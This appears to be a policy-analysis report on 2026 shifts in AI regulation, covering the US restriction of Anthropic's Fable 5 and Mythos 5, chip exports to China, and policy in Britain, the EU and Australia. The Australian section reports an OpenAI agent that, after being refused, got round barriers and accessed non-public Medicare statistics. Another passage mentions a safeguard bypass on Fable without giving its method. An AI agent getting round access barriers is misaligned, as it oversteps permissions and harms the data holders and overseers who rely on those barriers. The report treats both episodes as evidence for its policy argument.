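Besides Mythos, The Week's *The White House's policy pivot* attributes the shift to new AI rules in other countries and the departure of David Sacks, who lost his post as Trump's AI "czar" in March. Sacks left before the Mythos announcement, so his absence may have given people like Bessent more influence. But his departure can't explain much on its own, because he kept his access to Trump and helped to stop the signing planned for May.

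Bessent's involvement in AI policy shows how information and commercial interests can mix. Mueller reports that he took a larger role after banks warned him that advanced models could endanger the systems banks use to send each other money. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, so a Treasury secretary has reason to worry about it even without lobbying. But the banks have also warned that letting non-bank companies use the same systems is risky, and some of those companies compete with them.

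Anthropic had a commercial interest in its warning about Mythos, because calling a product dangerously capable also advertises it. Tom's Hardware notes that some analysts doubted Anthropic's dramatic account, since cheaper models had found flaws about as well in some studies. But some officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because the NSA had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's Microsoft software. Even if Anthropic had exaggerated, the warning could have changed policy as long as officials believed it.

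### The June restrictions

In June the administration moved from warnings to orders. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the first days in detail, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the rest of the month from the company's side.

- On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on testing, Anthropic announced that 150 more organisations would get access to Mythos Preview.
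- On 9 June it released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners.
- On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either version. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both off.
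- On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models.
- On 7 July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later.

The order to Anthropic had such a wide effect because, under American export law, giving a foreign national access to a controlled model counts as exporting it, even if that person lives in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

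The order came one day after Jassy's call, which fits the explanation that a security finding prompted it. The way the order ended also fits. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

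The seriousness of the finding fits the security explanation less well. Anthropic tested weaker models, including a competitor's, and found they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is also odd that the order covered Mythos 5, because officials learned nothing new about that version from a way around Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

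Officials' older worry about who had access to Mythos better explains why the order included Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan summarise reporting by The Washington Post that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. (A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.) The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the order may have been ready in advance. If so, officials were prepared to issue an order because they distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners, and Amazon's report explains why it came on 12 June.

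### Why Amazon reported its own partner

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and provides most of its cloud computing. Amazon's report led the government to shut down Anthropic's best products just after Anthropic had filed to go public. Officials had good reason to take the report seriously, because companies seldom invent dangers that would hurt their own investments.

Amazon has conflicting interests, however. It sells computing to governments, which gives it a reason to appear vigilant, and it makes its own AI models. Bessent could not have separated the information from Amazon's commercial interests just by listening to Jassy on the phone. He could have asked CAISI, the government's testing centre, to repeat Amazon's test before anyone issued an order. CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according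 to Anthropic.

Accounts differ on how the call came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the problem during a scheduled call about something else, and told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If officials did ask, they may already have been looking for a problem with Fable, and the report would explain their actions less well.

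Axios found that at least five other companies also called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. Knowing which companies they were would help test the security explanation. Calls from banks would support it, while calls from competing AI firms would look more like lobbying.

### Whether OpenAI got the same treatment

The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the June order could have been a continuation of its dispute with the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about security. Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

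GPT-5.6 offers a way to test this. On 13 June, Axios reported that an official had said any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. At the time, this could have been an excuse for singling out one company. Within two weeks, officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners because of its "Mythos-like" ability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives that description some support, reporting that the top version was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill but did not reach the company's highest danger level. Officials had stated a rule in advance and then applied it to a company on much better terms with the White House, which is stronger evidence than any reason they could have given afterwards.

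The government was much gentler with OpenAI, though. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its models and then received an order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI received a request, and a White House official later insisted that the company had never needed permission, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports. The difference is partly because OpenAI had not yet released its model and had just seen what happened to a company that argued. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times about Fable's launch and heard no objection. The security explanation accounts for the limits on both companies, but Anthropic's harsher treatment may stem from the old quarrel.

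Anthropic's own position should be checked in the same way. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models on 10 June. Two days later, his company objected when the government blocked a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) still supported a power to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. This is consistent with Amodei's earlier call, and the order gave no details of the danger, so the complaint was reasonable. But the position also suits Anthropic, since a company can nearly always find fault with the process when a decision goes against it.

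### Structural power, premise by premise

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, and the government still shut down its best products in an evening. This is awkward for the theory of structural power, according to which governments avoid upsetting large investors even if the investors never lobby. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, set out the classic version in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and in his essay *The Market as Prison* (1982). It rests on four premises:

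1. In a market economy, private firms make most of the decisions about what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ.
2. A government can forbid firms to do things, but it can't order them to invest, so it has to offer them good conditions.
3. Voters punish leaders when investment falls and jobs disappear.
4. Leaders know this and want to stay in office.

Leaders will therefore avoid policies that they expect to reduce investment, even if no company has asked them to or made a threat. Managers who cancel a factory after a tax rise may only be protecting their profits, but the government is hurt just as much as if they had meant to punish it.

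Each premise has its critics. The first is weaker if a government can invest directly or buy part of a company. The second overstates how easily firms can leave, since they can't move a half-built data centre to another country. Voters may also dislike the investment, as they did in Piqua, where they recalled the mayor who had welcomed Meta. And leaders act on what they believe about investment, so they may give in to a bluff or overlook a real risk of losing it.

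A broader objection is that governments always depend on private investment, so dependence alone can't explain why an official was relaxed in March and strict in June. David Vogel, in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), pointed out that American business lost many political fights around 1970 and won many a decade later, though it controlled investment throughout. He argued that business does better when people are worried about the economy, so a researcher can at least check whether policy changes coincide with periods of economic worry.

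Pepper Culpepper, whose earlier work explained why business usually wins on subjects that voters ignore, made structural power easier to test. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), he and Raphael Reinke argued that governments and banks depend on each other. During the 2008 financial crisis, the American government could press even healthy banks to take public money on its terms, because those banks did most of their business in the United States. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could turn the British government down. Culpepper and Reinke also distinguished power that works automatically, through officials' own fears, from power that managers use on purpose by threatening to leave.

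### Whether AI investment protects the firms

American AI firms resemble the American banks more than HSBC. Their computers, investors and many of their customers are in the United States, so Anthropic could not credibly threaten to move abroad over the June order. A limit on one company also does little harm to national investment, because its customers can buy from a competitor. Structural power should therefore protect firms better against rules that would slow the whole industry than against limits on one company.

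The record fits this explanation fairly well. The administration kept a binding order on Anthropic for 18 days but never made testing a legal duty for all frontier AI firms. Trump also cancelled the May signing because he feared losing America's lead. On 2 July he said that AI needed some guardrails but as little interference as possible, and that his government would act quickly when it saw a danger (高, 2026, *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？*).

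Successful lobbying would produce the same pattern, and the firms did lobby. To isolate structural power, a researcher would need a case in which officials softened a rule before any company knew about it. For example, a Treasury memo recommending a shorter testing period because of its likely effect on data-centre construction would be good evidence if nobody in the industry had seen the draft.

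Apart from investment, the government also depended on Anthropic because it wanted to use Mythos. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described a White House that had come to need the company it was fighting. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos because there might not be enough computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. If the report is right, officials tried to limit access to Mythos partly because they valued it so highly, although most people would expect dependence to make officials less restrictive.

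### Public stakes in Intel and OpenAI

A government can tie itself more closely to a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 the United States converted grants to Intel, the American chip maker, into shares at $20.47 each. According to 高, it got about 9.9% of the company for about $8.9 billion. Structural power does not explain the deal well, because the government took something valuable from a company that needed its money. But the government now gains when Intel's shares rise, which gives its officials a new reason to help the company. The shares later rose a lot, and in May 2026 Trump said he should have asked for more.

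OpenAI is a frontier AI firm, so a public stake in it would matter more for AI policy. By early July 2026 its executives had begun talks about giving the US government 5% of the company. Under the proposal, each leading American AI developer would put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's part would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The talks were still conceptual, and any deal might need Congress's approval.

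It is uncertain how far a 5% stake would soften regulation. If a strict testing law reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion, or roughly $13 for each American, which few voters would notice. The effect on regulation could grow if all the large developers joined and politicians began to promise bigger dividends. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving a public fund half of the voting shares in the main AI companies. His plan would give the government a stronger financial interest in the companies, but also enough votes to make them accept tests without a new law.

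OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in a policy paper in April, two months before officials restricted GPT-5.6, so the restrictions can't have given it the idea. They may have made it more eager to talk, though. The talks became public while the model was still restricted, and Altman had spoken to Lutnick about both the stake and the model, so an offer of shares could have been a way to get gentler treatment.

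### Selling chips to a rival

If rivalry with China were driving American policy, we would expect the government to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies. The United States began to restrict these sales in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked even the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

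Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The H200 is a powerful chip that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Until then officials had started from the assumption that they would refuse a licence, and now they would judge each application separately. The terms were as follows:

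- The seller had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) explain.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.
- Trump imposed a 25% duty on 14 January on imports of similar chips into the United States, according to Covington (2026). Nvidia sent the chips through the United States on their way to China, so the government could collect the duty.

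Defenders of the sales said that they, too, were competing with China. The Federal Register text (2026) presents the change as necessary for American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said in a statement from his bureau, BIS, that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would do America a disservice (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Defenders reasoned that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips keep depending on an American supplier, while Chinese chip makers lose the customers they need to improve. Critics replied that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power and that every H200 helped them catch up.

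If the defenders were right, Chinese companies would buy many H200s. By 13 January, two days before the rule took effect, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Six months later, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first limited shipments reached China in August, and Beijing approved them case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, gave no reason for the halt. For much of the year the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep the H200 out of China,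 perhaps because it also expected the chips to create dependence.

Other explanations fit the approval at least as well. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the approval followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, and months of lobbying by Huang. The sales may therefore have been part of a wider trade bargain, a favour to Nvidia or both. They also raised money, though a 25% duty on $2.4 billion would bring in only about $600 million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. He may have believed in the strategy or been under pressure himself.

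Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes a White House meeting at which technology executives successfully pressed for more exports of AI chips. The meeting took place on 10 December, two days after Trump announced the H200 sales, so it could have influenced the terms of the January rule but not the announcement.

Rivalry with China is hard to test as an explanation because it can justify opposite policies. In January the Commerce Department opened the way for Chinese companies to buy American chips. In June it stopped British and French users from using an American model, though Anthropic already barred users in China. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the technique Amazon found, which would make rivalry a better explanation of the June order. But Semafor could not establish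 what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. Before looking at the evidence, a researcher should decide whether "rivalry" means keeping technology from China or keeping China dependent on American suppliers, and then test only that version.

### Predictions and observations

For this reason, the table lists the two versions of the rivalry explanation in separate rows. It also includes the quarrel with Anthropic as a competing explanation for the June order.

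| Explanation | Predicted timing | Predicted target | Predicted wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security finding | Soon after officials learn of a danger, with relief once it is fixed | Any model with the same ability | What the model can do | Good fit on timing. Officials limited both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the June finding was less serious than the response |
| Quarrel with Anthropic | After a new dispute | Anthropic only | The company's conduct | Poor fit on target, since OpenAI also faced limits, but it may explain the harsher order |
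| Structural power | When firms are planning investment or the economy looks weak | Leniency for the whole industry | Jobs and growth | Partial fit. No general testing duty, but lobbying could explain that too |
| Public ownership | After the government acquires shares | Leniency for the companies it partly owns | Returns for taxpayers | Too early to test for frontier AI firms, because the OpenAI talks produced no deal by early July |
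| Rivalry: keep technology from China | After a Chinese advance | Chinese buyers and users, not allies | Denying China an advantage | Poor fit. The government approved H200 sales to China and cut off allies from Fable |
| Rivalry: keep China dependent | When Chinese suppliers threaten to replace American ones | Sales of chips good enough to attract Chinese buyers | American technology leadership | Good fit on wording, but Chinese companies received few chips before the autumn |
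| Trade bargain or lobbying by Nvidia | After a summit or a meeting with Huang | Nvidia and similar chip makers | American leadership, or money for the government | Good fit on timing for the approval in December 2025 |

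## Comparing Britain, the European Union and Australia

Most of the changes examined so far happened in one country under one president, so it is hard to tell how much they were due to AI and how much to Donald Trump. Britain, the European Union and Australia have also changed course since 2024. Britain promised a binding law but has not introduced one. The EU passed a law and then postponed part of it. Australia proposed rules, dropped them and now plans tougher ones. All three deal with the same AI companies and models, so the differences between them probably come from institutions, incentives or local events.

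### What three cases can show

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) describes the ideal comparison as one between two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the outcomes differ, that one difference is at least part of the cause. Governments never match this closely. Britain, the EU and Australia differ in size, in how they make law, in how much they rely on the United States, and in whether they have a leading AI company to protect. Even five such differences, each a yes or no, give 32 possible combinations, and three governments can cover at most three of them, so several explanations will always fit.

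The governments also influence each other. If Australian ministers dropped their rules partly because Brussels was about to postpone its own, the two changes are not independent evidence. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. All three governments have also had to deal with the Trump administration, which objects to foreign rules on American technology companies.

Three cases can't prove what caused a change, but they can rule out some general claims. For example, one government that hopes for AI investment and also regulates AI firms is enough to refute the claim that governments hoping for investment never regulate.

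### Britain's missing bill

Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment later that month in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. More than two years later there was still no bill, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Labour had won a majority of more than 150 seats, so it could have passed one. Ministers chose not to legislate, whereas a divided Congress helps to explain the lack of a federal law in the United States.

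Britain delayed its AI bill in steps. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law would come within the next year. In January 2025 the government published an AI plan that put growth first. On 11 February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit where JD Vance spoke. By the end of that month, Labour sources had told the Guardian that ministers had put off the bill to stay in step with Trump. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, this time so that ministers could write a broader bill that also covered copyright.

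Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. He said it would not deal with bias or free speech and would concentrate on dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute in 2023 to test frontier models before and after their release, and it continued to do so. The timing of the change suggests that Kyle chose "security" with Washington in mind, though the word also fits the narrower remit.

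On the day of the renaming, Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using AI in public services. It signed another with OpenAI on 21 July 2025, which covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in government, and more sharing of technical information with the institute. Neither memorandum was legally binding or committed the government to buy anything, but both show what ministers wanted from the companies they had promised to regulate.

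### Did AI lobbying of ministers rise elevenfold?

In November 2026, a claim circulated in Britain that AI lobbying of ministers had risen elevenfold since 2022. It comes from *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), an analysis of official records by the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK. The analysis found 42 AI-related engagements in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025, which is consistent with an elevenfold rise.

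The words "of ministers" are slightly wrong, because the count includes ordinary members of the Scottish Parliament, but this makes little difference to the result. The group found 103 Scottish meetings since 2022. Even if all of them took place in 2025, UK ministers would still have had nearly 400 AI-related meetings that year, at least nine times as many as in 2022.

The choice of starting year matters more. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so few companies had a reason to put AI on an agenda for most of that year. Some of the growth must come from companies that were already meeting ministers and began to talk about AI, like the American lobbyists who added AI to their filings. The figure also counts meetings rather than money, and it doesn't show what each company asked for. Transparency International UK classified the Scottish meetings by content, and found that visitors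 argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure in 63% of them and discussed AI's risks in 9%.

The number of contacts is probably higher than the records show. Ministers don't have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls with lobbyists, and their special advisers don't have to declare any contact. In May 2026 the Guardian found that a business adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies.

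The meetings most relevant to explaining the missing bill took place in the second half of 2024, before the delay began. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in those six months. *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* (Stacey and Milmo, 2025) found that Kyle met people from or close to the technology sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor. The companies may have talked Labour out of its promise, or a minister who already wanted growth from technology may have invited them in. The timing fits both explanations equally well. Notes of what the companies asked for would help to distinguish between them, but the published lists give only a few words on each meeting.

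### Burnham's warning and Reynolds's refusal

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in 2026, has made AI safety a large part of his foreign policy. In September he told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to control the technology.

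At home Burnham's ministers were less keen on rules. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said around the same time that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer Breese quotes thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers that train on unlicensed work risk being sued by its owners, but this is different from a ban.

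On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement on four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The Budget had just added £500 million for frontier model testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

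Burnham explained in unusual detail what had persuaded him. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, Burnham quotes a letter he had received the day before, in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had also spoken to the heads of AI companies, and some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene.

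Most of this supports the idea that Burnham was responding to security findings, as does a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI had enabled. However, he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so the letter can explain the urgency of his November warning but not why he took up the subject. His conversations two days earlier with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also count as private access, even though they seem to have pushed him towards constraint. Both men had proposed ways to restrain frontier AI that year and had an interest in what the restraints would be.

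Six days after Burnham's warning, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law. He said testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might pass such a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models, a concern first reported by the Guardian and included in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

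This differs from the usual argument about structural power because Reynolds was worried about losing models, not investment. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or reports of incidents. The institute therefore gives ministers both evidence for regulating AI firms and a reason not to upset them.

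Reynolds has a point about early access, because a company could stop sharing its unreleased models without leaving the British market. His broader fear is less well supported. Britain lost access to a frontier model in June 2026, when it had no such law, because the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The EU has had binding duties for frontier models since August 2025, and the main American companies still sell there. Reynolds could reply that the EU is a much bigger market and harder to leave. Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, takes the opposite view from Reynolds and says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

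Reynolds's own government may also be seeking more power than his interview suggested. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This does not necessarily contradict Reynolds, because the government could have the power to test some models without requiring companies to have every model tested. But if Parliament passes the clause as Smith describes it, Britain will have legal power over frontier AI firms, whatever ministers call it. The clause is therefore better evidence of the government's stance than either man's remarks, and its final wording will be better evidence still.

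### Mistral and the French campaign

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, later added one (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). That chapter is the part of the Act that matters most to frontier AI firms, and in late 2023 France tried to weaken it greatly.

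In May 2022, when France chaired the Council of the EU, it circulated a draft with duties for general-purpose AI. A chair looks for compromises, so this may not have been what France itself wanted. By November 2023, three French researchers had founded Mistral, which France hoped would compete with OpenAI. That month, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of such duties, at first without penalties.

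Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and later became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the draft Act would damage European competitiveness. That September he joined a committee advising the French government on generative AI, alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. He was therefore advising both Mistral and the government while the government was deciding its position on rules for Mistral's products.

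This is a textbook case of the revolving door, but it doesn't show that O changed France's position. President Emmanuel Macron had wanted French technology champions for years and might have defended Mistral without any help from O. *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a political scientist who says Mensch has close ties to Macron himself. Germany also had a young AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, so it didn't need a former French minister to persuade it. Early drafts of the three countries' proposal would be the best evidence, especially if they contained wording from Mistral.

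The campaign was only partly successful. In December 2023 negotiators kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with lighter paperwork for free, open ones. The heaviest duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, fall mainly on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The models Mistral had released by then were far below the EU threshold. Macron complained about the deal within days, which suggests that France had wanted much more.

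### What the digital omnibus postponed

The EU published the Act in July 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A month earlier, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to cover general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A Commission spokesman replied on 4 July that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay, in a package called the digital omnibus.

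The delay covers only some of what the companies wanted. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that most duties on high-risk systems move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the Commission can still enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The delay mainly helps businesses that use AI or build it into other products. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes banks' relief, though from August banks still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot. Frontier AI firms gain mostly indirectly, because their customers have fewer rules to worry about.

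The omnibus also expanded the restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate fake images made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Europe did delay its AI law, but recording the delay as a softer stance towards frontier AI firms would be mostly wrong.

The Commission gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so was official guidance. Many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without these, the Commission argued, companies would face higher costs than the EU had intended. Its first proposal fits this explanation well, because it tied the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards and set a final date in case the standards were never finished. Parliament and the member governments replaced this arrangement with fixed dates.

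But the standards were already late in July 2025, when the spokesman ruled out a pause. Perhaps he spoke too broadly, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said in June that parts of the Act might have to wait if the standards weren't ready. Or political pressure may have grown afterwards. The Trump administration was complaining about European technology rules, and worries about growth had been rising since Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a gloomy report on European competitiveness in 2024. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the EU's talk of "simplification" echoes that report. She thinks the Act regulates too much, and complains that Brussels only gave itself more time.

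Rojas reports that the technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, 55% more than in 2021. But the rules on frontier AI firms' own models survived, and we would expect those to go first if the firms had been behind the delay. One reason they survived may be that most of the firms already had terms they could accept. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that gave them a simpler way to comply, although Meta refused. The Commission's practical reasons and pressure from the wider European economy explain the pattern better than lobbying by frontier AI firms does.

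### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for general-purpose models and AI in high-risk settings. Husic lost his post in May 2025, after Labor won re-election, because of a fight between party factions over Cabinet seats. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. On 2 December the government published a national AI plan that left out the guardrails and relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute.

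At least three explanations fit. The guardrails had lost their main supporter, the government's economists had advised against them, and Australia wanted investment. That same month, OpenAI partnered with the Australian company NextDC on a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney. But ministers did not give AI firms everything they asked for. In October, the government had refused to let them train models on copyrighted work without permission, which frustrated both OpenAI and Anthropic.

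On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. The agent saw no personal medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had been "told 'no'" and found a way round some of the barriers.

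The breach doesn't fully explain Australia's turn back towards regulation, because the government set up an Office of AI to oversee national standards in July, two months before it knew about the breach. It had also begun to talk more toughly about regulation and was preparing AI laws for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A timeline of the government's decisions should place the breach at 10 September, when the government found out, because dating it to 18 June would wrongly make it a possible cause of the July decision.

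The breach seems to have had more effect on what the rules would contain. On 10 November ministers announced plans for a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the grounds for penalties, which include refusing independent checks of a model and failing to notify the government quickly of a cyber incident. The second closely matches what OpenAI had failed to do. Ministers announced the plan even though an OpenAI executive had apologised to members of parliament in October and described new safety measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

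Australia has only a plan so far, and parts of it are vaguer than the coverage suggested. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) was one of several reports of a coming duty. On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government could follow that recommendation and still reject mandatory reporting, though this would embarrass ministers, whose own announcement went further. Another recommendation was to consider a new criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

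Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, but said there might be more serious ones in other areas. Fear of a worse incident could explain his response, and so could public worry about AI. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, before anyone in Australia knew about the breach, 64% of people said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Medicare is also one of the country's best-loved institutions, so few politicians would want to defend a company whose software had broken into it.

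### Which explanations the comparison weakens

| | Starting position | Pressure | Change | Law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models | Hopes of growth, closeness to Washington and fear of losing access to models; later, warnings from its own institute | Put off the bill in 2025; issued stronger warnings and spent more on testing and defence in 2026 | No general law on frontier AI. A bill before Parliament may allow inspections |
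| European Union | A binding Act, published in 2024 | Late standards, worries about competitiveness, American complaints and industry lobbying | Postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 but kept those on general-purpose models | Binding duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission can enforce |
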